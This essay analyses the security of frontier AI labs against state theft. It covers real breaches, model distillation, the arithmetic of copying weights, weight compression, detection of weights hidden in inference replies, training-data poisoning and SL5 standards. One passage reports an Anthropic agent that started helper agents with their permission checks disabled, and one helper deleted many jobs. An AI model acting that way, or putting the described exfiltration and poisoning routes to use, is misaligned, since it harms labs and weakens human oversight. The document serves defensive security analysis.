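Judging labs' security from a break-in at a lab takes fewer inferences than judging it from the attacks on Natanz or Microsoft, and it doesn't depend on whether labs are better defended than some other victim. But a break-in is evidence only about the asset that the intruder reached. Access to a lab's messages, for example, shows very little about the security of the servers that hold its weights.

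### A forum at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *New York Times* story that revealed the theft. It is unclear how the hacker got in.

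In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board that a hacker had accessed internal details of the company's AI. They did not tell law enforcement because they thought the breach was limited, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Fortune (2024) reports that the company did not believe the hacker had ties to a foreign government. That may well be right, but it was OpenAI's own assessment. The public learned of the theft about 15 months later, only because two people told a newspaper.

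The intruder who read OpenAI's technical discussions in 2023 got technical details, which are much harder for a lab to confine than model weights. If a lone hacker could read those discussions, a state could have read them too, and probably for longer.

### Ding's copies of Google's designs

Linwei Ding had been a software engineer at Google for three years when he began copying its files. According to trial evidence described in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The pages described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, including its custom chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands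 of chips work together as a supercomputer.

If ten pages take up 100 kilobytes, as in the earlier example, 2,000 pages come to 20 megabytes. A network that let out only one megabit per second would have passed them in

20 × 8 = 160 seconds.

The transfer limit that would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model by six months would have delayed Ding by less than three minutes. BeyondCorp, the system Google built after Aurora, would not have been much more effective, because Ding was a real employee. To stop him, Google would have needed tighter limits on what each engineer could open, or an alarm for bulk copying that someone acted on.

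It is less clear how useful the files were to Ding. He told potential investors in China that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer as responding that prosecutors were describing "stuff that he never actually did". Like the engineers behind the J-20, he would have had to turn documents into working hardware, and without Google's suppliers or staff.

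In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Chhabria found no indication that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". The January verdict therefore does not prove that China stole Google's AI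 secrets.

The ruling is only mildly reassuring for a lab, because a government that pays well for expertise can attract stolen secrets without using spies. Ding began the thefts while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. He later applied to a government-sponsored program in Shanghai that recruits experts, and promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

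Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Su Bin, who worked with Chinese officers on the fighter thefts, got 46 months. The threat of prison, which Aschenbrenner counted among the reasons a lab needs the government, now looks fairly weak for a thief whom prosecutors can't tie to a foreign state.

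### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

Anthropic invites outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems, and in October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral tested them with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales and personnel. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

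Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that the agents never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, its AI model. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* story, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours that Cathedral claims the breach took do not include this failed attempt. The failed attempt helps Anthropic's reputation more than its security, because an intruder can choose the easiest way in.

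Both companies had commercial interests at stake. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, makes AI security tools and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic needed to reassure its customers. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security, breaking some of the test's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

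They disagree less about the facts than their quarrel suggests. Anthropic's list of what stayed safe doesn't include the Slack messages about its models, and it is unknown how much a rival could have learned from them. Alex Stamos, the security consultant who had criticized how much Google's engineers could open in 2009, reviewed the draft for the *Post*. He thought the problem Cathedral found was significant and common to most companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. An employee who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September had made a similar complaint about its reliance on ordinary commercial products.

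An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Post* that if a few young people with a new company could do this, foreign competitors might not be far behind. Ladish and Heim reasoned the same way from the teenagers who stole from Nvidia. The inference is stronger here because the victim was a leading lab. A test that a small company finishes in days looks more like RAND's OC2 or OC3 than a state's standard operation, although AI agents make it hard to compare staff numbers. So an attacker much weaker than a state could reach at least one leading lab's internal messages.

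Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. That is far quicker than the nine months the SolarWinds backdoor went unreported. But a tester with permission has less reason to hide than a spy, and so is easier to catch.

According to 凤凰网's summary, hackers used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026, then warned that the AI industry was not ready for the risks of its own technology. An intelligence service would be unlikely to publicize a successful break-in.

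### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

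On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, after a listening device was found in an OpenAI conference room. According to the complaint, cameras had recorded him near the room about six times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he had left a bag in another room with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

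Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). He is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

Prosecutors have suggested a Saudi connection, mainly to argue that Alfozan might flee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that they described frequent messages between him and a member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his bail. The defense disputes that he would flee. In November his lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied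 that the investigation was not over. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The case is so far an accusation against one employee, and the suspected state involvement is unproven.

Whoever hid the recorder, the method is close to DasSarma's example of a friendly stranger with a USB device. It needed no zero-day and no network. At the rate used earlier for a hacked phone, two days of continuous sound take up

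7.2 megabytes × 48 hours ≈ 346 megabytes,

which fits on the cheapest memory card. Leaving phones outside the room, a sensible precaution against Pegasus, would have done nothing about it. A lab would also have to inspect its meeting rooms and control who enters them.

### Getting a model's abilities without breaking in

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities as a customer, through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. American AI companies have accused Chinese labs of distilling their models on a large scale. This typically breaks the terms of service but does not involve breaking into the American company's network.

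The imitator opens accounts, sends in a great many questions and saves the replies. It then trains its own model to predict each reply, token by token. If a reply to the question x consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the imitating model gives to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1, and falls to about 0.1 once the model has learned to give the token a probability of 0.9. Over millions of replies, the model picks up the original's knowledge and ways of reasoning in the areas the questions covered.

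Suppose the imitator collects 10 million replies of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of the running cost that RAND cited in 2024, producing them would cost

10,000,000 × $0.005 = $50,000.

Companies charge more than their costs, and the strongest models may cost far more to run. Even at a hundred times this figure, the bill would be $5 million, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4. At about four bytes per token, the replies would fill 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of a two-terabyte model. An egress limit can't block these replies, because the lab's business is sending answers to customers. The lab has to spot suspicious accounts instead, and the imitator can spread its questions over many accounts.

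A model made by distillation is less valuable than the original's weights. The imitator still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. The imitator also sees only the words the original model produced, while a thief with the weights can read the probability of every word it might have produced, which would be much better training data. Nobody outside a lab can distill a model that the lab has not released, which makes distillation a poor substitute for theft if a state wants the newest and most dangerous systems.

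Sometimes a state can get the help it needs by using a model, without having its weights. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organizations, as Chowdhary recounts.

This matters for the original argument's third premise, that states will want what the labs have at least as much as they wanted what earlier victims had. A state that can buy or imitate most of a model's abilities has less reason to spend a billion dollars stealing it. The premise is most likely to hold for unreleased models and the methods behind them.

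### Which comparisons hold up

| Case | Way in | What the intruder reached | Who it was | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Internal messaging; first step unclear | Discussions of new technology | A hacker with no known ties to a state | Russian and Chinese hackers reading email |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | An employee's own access | Designs for AI supercomputers | An engineer hoping to profit in China | The insider theft of the CIA's tools |
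| Anthropic, 2026 | Flaws in suppliers' software | Personnel data, transcripts, messages about models | A security startup with permission to test | The flaws in Exchange |
| OpenAI conference room, 2026 | A hidden recorder | Unknown | An employee, according to prosecutors; he denies it | A hacked phone in a meeting |

The comparison with insiders is the strongest. Ding, like the CIA's programmer, took files he could already open, and in both cases the owner failed to stop the copying. But insiders complicate the short chain of inequalities because they start with access that an outside attacker would have to gain. Ding's theft shows that a state could have got the same designs by recruiting someone in his position. A state could easily match the kind of offers that seem to have tempted him.

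Suppliers are a weakness for labs too. In Cathedral's test, the agents got in through flaws in products that Anthropic had connected to its own systems. This is closer to Hafnium's use of flaws in Exchange than to SolarWinds, where the attackers tampered with an update. A backdoor inserted into software on a lab's training servers would be much more serious, but Cathedral's test did not involve one.

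These four cases do not test whether the more spectacular state operations would work against an AI lab. None involved a zero-click attack on a researcher's phone, a program carried across an air gap, or sabotage of a model during training, and none required an intruder to move terabytes past a lab's defenses. Ding's pages would fit in one or two emails, and two days of recorded talk would be less than a five-thousandth the size of a two-terabyte model.

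As far as the companies have said, nobody took model weights in any of these cases. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen some, and the four cases neither confirm nor refute him. They came to light through a leak to a newspaper, two prosecutions and a startup that wanted attention, all of which a careful intelligence service would try to avoid. There is now direct evidence that a state could steal a leading lab's methods, but the evidence that one could steal its weights still comes from state operations against other victims.

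## How AI labs' assets and systems compare with those of the victims

How closely a lab resembles the earlier victims depends on which assets an attacker wants. Notes on a training method are about as easy to steal as email, which states have taken from many organizations. Model weights take up terabytes, and only two of the earlier thefts may have involved that much data.

### Weights

RAND chose to study model weights partly because it thought a lab had a better chance of protecting them than of protecting a model's architecture. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many people need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster. The weights are also in constant use, but most users need only the model's answers. A lab can therefore keep the weights on a few servers, behind an interface that returns answers but does not let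 anyone copy the file.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) reported that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, but expected this to become less common. Old versions of a model are also a risk. DasSarma advised on 80,000 Hours that a lab should encrypt them and move them to storage that takes hours to restore, with an alarm that goes off if anybody tries to restore them.

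A thief who steals a model once has it permanently. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral. It did not attribute either leak to a state.

How quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants them for. A company trying to compete needs a model as good as its rivals' latest, so last year's is of little use. Someone who wants help building a weapon can keep using the same model for years, because newer releases don't make it less capable.

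In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would do little for China. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research itself, because China could immediately use it to build a better one, even if the stolen model stayed useful for only a few months.

### Algorithmic secrets

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that labs should secure their methods years before their weights. At the time, labs were already developing the methods that later models would depend on, such as ways to keep improving models once training text ran short, but the weights most worth stealing did not exist yet. Labs had also stopped publishing their advances, so rivals could no longer learn about them from papers.

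He thought that stolen methods could be worth more to China than a much larger supply of chips. He estimated that methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same computing power goes about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as far each year, and a two-year lead is worth ten times the computing power. RAND cited an estimate that the computing power needed for the same result halves every eight months, which would make a two-year lead worth eight times (2^3) the computing power. But these figures cover everything the field learns in two years. A thief who steals one method gets only part of that benefit, and loses the advantage once other labs discover the method themselves.

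According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, often through online services that he considered easy to hack. A Chinese lab could also offer one of these people $100 million to change jobs.

DasSarma was less worried about stolen designs, at least for Nvidia's chips. On 80,000 Hours, DasSarma said that by the time a rival had turned the files into a product, Nvidia would have moved on to a new generation. The rival would need continuing access to Nvidia's secrets and an outstanding team of engineers. Competitors could already dissolve a chip's casing in acid and study the circuit under a microscope, and AMD sold comparable chips that few people used for AI because its software was not as good. Wiblin, who owned Nvidia shares, noticed that the price did not move when the theft became public.

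This argument applies only partly to a lab's methods. They also go out of date, but a rival can use them much sooner than it can use hardware designs. A spy who reads a lab's messages for two years also learns much more than one who copies them once. A lab should therefore worry most about long-term intruders when protecting its methods, though a single intrusion may be enough to steal its weights.

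The case for protecting methods before model weights has weakened since 2024, and labs can no longer put off securing weights, because the models Aschenbrenner anticipated may be close. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

### Source code and the integrity of training

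A lab's source code includes the programs that train, test and run its models. It is much smaller than the weights, and most engineers need to read some of it. It also contains many of the lab's algorithmic secrets in working form. Thiergart noted that such a secret can be "just a couple lines of code". An attacker can use a stolen copy immediately, but it goes out of date as the lab's engineers rewrite the code. It can also help the attacker plan sabotage.

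An attacker can sabotage training without stealing anything from a lab or even breaking into it. Labs collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker can plant harmful examples on a website and wait for labs to collect them. RAND repeats a rumor that GPT-4 was trained on more than 10 terabytes of data. At six bytes a word, that is about 1.7 trillion words, which would take one person more than 12,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

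People can therefore check only what software flags. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping attacks by the most capable states, concludes that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

One successful act of sabotage could also damage later models, since labs increasingly use their models to build the next ones. But an attacker who plants examples in the training data can't be sure that they will survive the lab's filters or have the intended effect. Thiergart expected the temptation to sabotage labs to grow as China catches up. A state whose own models are just as good has little to gain from stealing a lab's weights, but may gain a great deal by setting the lab back.

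### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. For a two-terabyte model at one gigabit per second,

8 × 2 trillion / 1 billion = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

The same calculation for smaller files and slower connections gives these times:

| What the thief sends | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
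|---|---|---|---|
| Two-terabyte model | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 185 days |
| The same model, compressed to a sixteenth | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| One gigabyte of source code | 8 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Ten-page description of a method | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

A delay of 185 days would make a stolen model less valuable to the thief. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, a rival could train an equally good model with about 40 percent less computing power by the end of the delay.

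Compression can remove most of that delay. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that small models could be compressed by a factor of 16 with little loss of performance. A lab should therefore base its limit on the compressed size of its model.

Splitting the file speeds up the theft only if the thief can send the parts over several connections at once. Ten connections, each limited to one megabit per second, would cut the transfer time from 185 days to 18.5. Splitting makes no difference if the lab limits the total traffic leaving its network.

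Someone with physical access to the servers can bypass the egress limit by copying the model onto a pocket-sized drive, which takes 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The limit therefore protects the model only as well as the lab controls who can plug devices into its servers.

The limit on outgoing data is harder to set for a public service. Suppose 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The service then sends out 3 terabytes a day, more than the model's two terabytes. If 1,000 servers share the work and each can send only its usual 3 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 667 days to send out the model from one server, but less than a week from 100.

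A lab can also check what its servers send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to detect a hacked server that hides pieces of the weights in its replies to customers. The system tests whether the model should have produced those replies.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) develops a version of the test that can run after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. It failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking even the compressed model would take about 33 trillion tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, producing them would cost about $170 million, more than twice the reported cost of training GPT-4. At the same rate, leaking the ten-page description as plain text, about 30 kilobytes, would take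 8 million tokens and cost about $40.

Checks like these can make stealing weights in bulk very slow, but they do little to protect small secrets. In 2024, RAND thought that protecting a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

### The attack surface

A leading lab has most of the weak points that let attackers into the earlier victims, and a few that none of those victims had. Its models run on other companies' machines as well as its own. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes Anthropic's concern that adding data centers enlarges its attack surface, because some providers have much better security than others.

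Chips also make a model harder to protect, since it has to be unencrypted while a chip is computing with it. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and that chipmakers' security promises do not cover physical attacks. A spy working in a data center could carry out such an attack, whereas Pegasus's users never had to touch the phones they hacked.

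Labs also rely on free software that strangers maintain. DasSarma described on 80,000 Hours how somebody changed a widely used JavaScript package so that it erased the drive of any computer it found to be in Russia or Belarus. Someone who controls a popular package could target an AI lab in much the same way, without having to break in first as the SVR did to tamper with SolarWinds' update.

Many people who don't work for a lab have some access to its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, roughly 50,000 people at outside vendors gave Anthropic feedback on its models' answers between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. In April 2026, contractors at such vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key let them use the models, including an unreleased one, for about two weeks, but they did not get the weights.

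AI agents are the newest part of the attack surface. 80,000 Hours warns that an agent might have wider access to a lab's systems than any employee, and could act across them faster than people could intervene. It is mainly concerned with agents that pursue their own goals, but an intruder who took over an agent would get the same access. DasSarma suggested that a lab whose staff all work in San Francisco should raise an alarm if someone tries to open files from Omaha. A hijacked agent would not set off that alarm, because it already runs inside the network.

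Anthropic has had trouble keeping track of its own agents. An employee gave one an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Nobody had been monitoring the helpers, so the company discovered them only through the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no records to confirm what the agent was trying to do. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the deletion.

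### The victims side by side

The table compares the main operations by what the attackers wanted and how well the victims had protected it. The last column covers both the asset and how the attackers got in.

| Case | Way in | Aim | Asset | Data moved out | Defenses | Closeness to an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Contractors' infected equipment | Sabotage | Centrifuges | Little needed beyond details of the plant | Isolated network with little checking inside | Fairly close for sabotage of training; distant for theft |
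| Aurora, at Google | A link and a browser zero-day | Spying | Source code; surveillance records | Unknown; a code server held about 600 gigabytes | Ordinary for 2009, with wide access to code | Very close for code |
| SolarWinds | A backdoor in an update | Spying | Email, documents, code | Unknown | Mixed; some victims were security experts | Close for documents and suppliers; distant for weights |
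| Hafnium | Zero-days in mail servers | Spying | Mailboxes | Unknown | Mixed; no fix available at first | Close for email |
| Storm-0558 | A stolen signing key | Spying | Officials' email | About 6 gigabytes from the State Department, at 100 kilobytes per email | Careless handling of keys | Close for email and cloud services |
| SVR, at Microsoft | A guessed password | Spying | Executives' email; some code | Unknown | No second login step on a test account | Close for email and code |
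| Pegasus | A zero-click message | Surveillance | Everything on a phone | About 7 megabytes per hour of speech | Good; fully updated phones | Close for conversations; distant for weights |
| Personnel records | A contractor's login | Spying | Files on 21.5 million people | Unknown | Poor for years | Distant, except for the contractor |
| Fighter designs | Break-ins at contractors and the Pentagon | Spying | Designs and test plans | Reported access to 50 terabytes; amount copied unknown | Uneven | Close for technical secrets |
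| CIA hacking tools | An insider | Leak | Software | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Shared passwords and uncontrolled thumb drives | Close for a disloyal employee |

Of these attackers, only those who stole the fighter designs and the CIA's tools may have taken as much data as a leading model contains. Neither is known to have faced an enforced limit on outgoing data, and the CIA's insider did not need a network. Pegasus got past the best everyday defenses in the table, but it collected only small amounts of data. No attacker in these cases took terabytes from a well-defended victim, as stealing the weights from a careful lab would require.

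The comparison is much less reassuring for a lab's other assets, such as email, source code and conversations. These are the usual targets of espionage, and states have stolen them from companies with larger security teams than most AI labs have.

### Which attackers the labs say they can resist

Anthropic does not claim to stop the most capable states. It protects its strongest models under a standard called ASL-3, which it designed to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack with new combinations of zero-days. The company adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers.

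Anthropic expanded the standard's exclusions in May 2025. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It now excludes any insider a state has compromised, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

Anthropic's statement is better evidence that today's labs would lose to a state attacker than any comparison with Natanz or Microsoft, because it comes from people who know the defenses and would rather reassure their customers. But an attacker the standard excludes might still fail, and the statement is weaker evidence about other labs, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect. A company also has a legal reason to promise too little rather than too much.

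Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and physical security keys. The public version of its report leaves out caveats on six of the ten. In 2024, Anthropic also described plans to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices like the one OpenAI later found.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises to encrypt unreleased weights, require several people to approve access, and restrict outgoing connections for running models. Those are sensible measures, but they are hard to place on RAND's scale because OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it expects to stop.

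OpenAI tightened its security when it could no longer rule out that its Astra model could attack well-defended systems by itself. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the new measures included isolated test environments and stronger encryption for weights. OpenAI also says it monitors for risky actions whenever Astra runs as an agent, including during training.

Outsiders' estimates are not much more encouraging. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that the labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, and that a few had started on parts of SL4. Both are informal impressions, but they suggest slow progress.

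Competition is one reason for that. Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy names security level SL4, which should stop most of a leading state's standard operations but not its priority ones.

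### Work toward SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025, is trying to make SL5, the highest security level, achievable for labs that want it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says its participants include decision-makers at AI labs, national security leaders and chip suppliers. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In its draft standard of March 2026, the group thanks security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Rob Joyce, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

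Suppose a researcher at a lab that follows the draft wants to study the lab's best model. The researcher enters a shielded building without a phone and works on a network with no outside connection. The weights are in a "weight enclave", a separate part of that network that runs only tested and approved code. The researcher sends in a question, and the answer comes out through hardware that caps the amount of data it carries. To stay under the cap, the enclave might send only the model's final answer, without its reasoning. If the lab needs to move the weights, staff carry them on encrypted disks.

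The hardware limit would still work if an attacker got malicious code into the enclave. Approval can fail to keep such code out, as it did at SolarWinds, where the company itself signed the backdoor. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit protects the weights only if they are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave.

The draft leaves several hard problems open. Labs might be unable to train one model across several sites, because the copies would need to exchange more data than the limit allows. The standard also calls for chips with security features that manufacturers take years to develop.

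Vetting employees may require the government's help, but Thiergart thought American security clearances took too long for an industry with so many foreign staff. Dividing information as strictly as government agencies do would also slow research too much. Thiergart was unsure whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, but without comparable physical protection, and had run work on them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether replies to users come from a particular set of weights.

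Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should treat SL5 as a national project. He led RAND's study of how to secure model weights, which warned in 2024 that the necessary work might take five years. Even the Task Force's faster schedule could be too slow. If Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 is right, labs may have models that can replace whole research teams a year or more before they can protect those models from an operation that a state has made a priority.

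## Whether past break-ins show that no company can resist

The work toward SL5 makes sense only if a company with extremely strong defenses has a real chance against a state. The break-ins that pessimists cite, at Google, Microsoft, the CIA and an isolated uranium plant, can't rule that out, because a list of victims leaves out every organization that kept the hackers out. To conclude that every company would lose, one would need to know how often states fail, and their failures are the hardest part of the record to see.

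### Missing failures and missing thefts

A company that repels an attack has little reason to announce it, and may never learn that a state was responsible. States therefore look more successful than they are, because many of their failures go unreported. Thefts that companies never notice also go unreported, which hides how much states have stolen.

Both errors can be large at once. Suppose states mount 1,000 operations against companies and 200 succeed. If 10 percent of the successes and 1 percent of the failures become public, people hear about 20 successes and 8 failures. States then appear to succeed

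20 / (20 + 8) ≈ 71 percent

of the time, although the true figure is 20 percent. Yet the public also knows about only a tenth of the thefts.

Ladish argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most state attacks go undetected, citing the many names on leaked NSA target lists that never otherwise became public. But the lists show only whom the NSA wanted to spy on. A name that never otherwise became public might belong to a victim who noticed nothing, a target the NSA failed to break into, or one it never tried to. Better evidence comes from the national security experts who told RAND that most major state attacks stay secret, since they were describing attacks they knew about.

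Even if undetected thefts are common, that doesn't show that strong defenses fail. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor and the State Department caught Storm-0558 because both watched their networks closely, while other victims of the same hackers had to be told. Many undetected victims may have had weaker defenses than the well-known victims. Others may have had excellent defenses but faced more skilled attackers, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say how many.

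The claim that today's labs would lose depends less on these missing cases. Still, one break-in shows only that a state can get past a certain level of defense, not that it usually does. A state that keeps trying is much more likely to get in eventually.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

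1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a company stops 95 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). If the company stops 99 percent, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The attacker needs 14 attempts for an even chance against the weaker company and 69 against the stronger one.

A state that would accept any leading lab's model has more chances to succeed. If five labs each stop 99 percent of attempts and the state tries twenty times at each, it has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one.

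Repeating an attack helps less if every attempt depends on the same flaw. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5 percent only because one lab in twenty has a flaw that the state can always exploit, and the other nineteen have none. The state then gets into one lab in twenty on its first attempt, and further attempts don't get it into any of the others.

Detection matters most if it ends the whole campaign. Let d be the chance that an attempt fails in a way that makes the state give up. Even with unlimited time, the state's chance of succeeding before that happens is only

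p / (p + d).

If d is 20 percent, this comes to 20 percent when p is 5 percent and about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. But companies find it hard to make a state give up. Microsoft revoked Storm-0558's stolen key, and the group went straight back to phishing. A government can threaten arrests, sanctions or retaliation, so it may be able to raise d in ways a company can't.

A company can also succeed by holding out until the model is no longer worth stealing. If a stolen model would be valuable for only a year, and a state can prepare five serious attempts in that time, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent.

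### Almost any target, but not all of them

Ladish thought that advanced states could compromise almost any target but had to choose among them. Budgets give a rough idea of how many targets they can pursue. RAND reports that the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. If each operation cost the maximum for its RAND category, that would pay for 370 standard operations or three priority ones. The true numbers could be much higher, since states can reuse their tools and infrastructure.

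This scarcity may be an ordinary company's best protection, but an AI lab can rely on it much less. Situational Awareness predicts that AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency, and a state that can fund only three priority operations could aim all three at AI labs.

Making attacks harder still helps a lab. If only a priority operation can get in, the lab is protected from the hundred or more standard operations that each leading state can run in a year. The lab also gains time if foreign governments are slow to recognize what it has. Ladish's view therefore supports spending heavily on security, even though it sounds like a reason to give up.

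### What the experts disagreed about

RAND based its estimates on the judgment of the 32 experts it interviewed, and did not measure how often attacks succeed. It showed the experts tentative scores, invited corrections, and then held workshops where experts debated the results. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 kinds of attack. Some gave ranges or comments that RAND could not average, so the published scores are RAND's sense of the central opinion.

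The scores assume a victim at about SL1, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many obstacles remain. They therefore can't show that no company could resist. But each score describes a single operation, and RAND notes that an attacker who made many attempts would have a better chance of succeeding.

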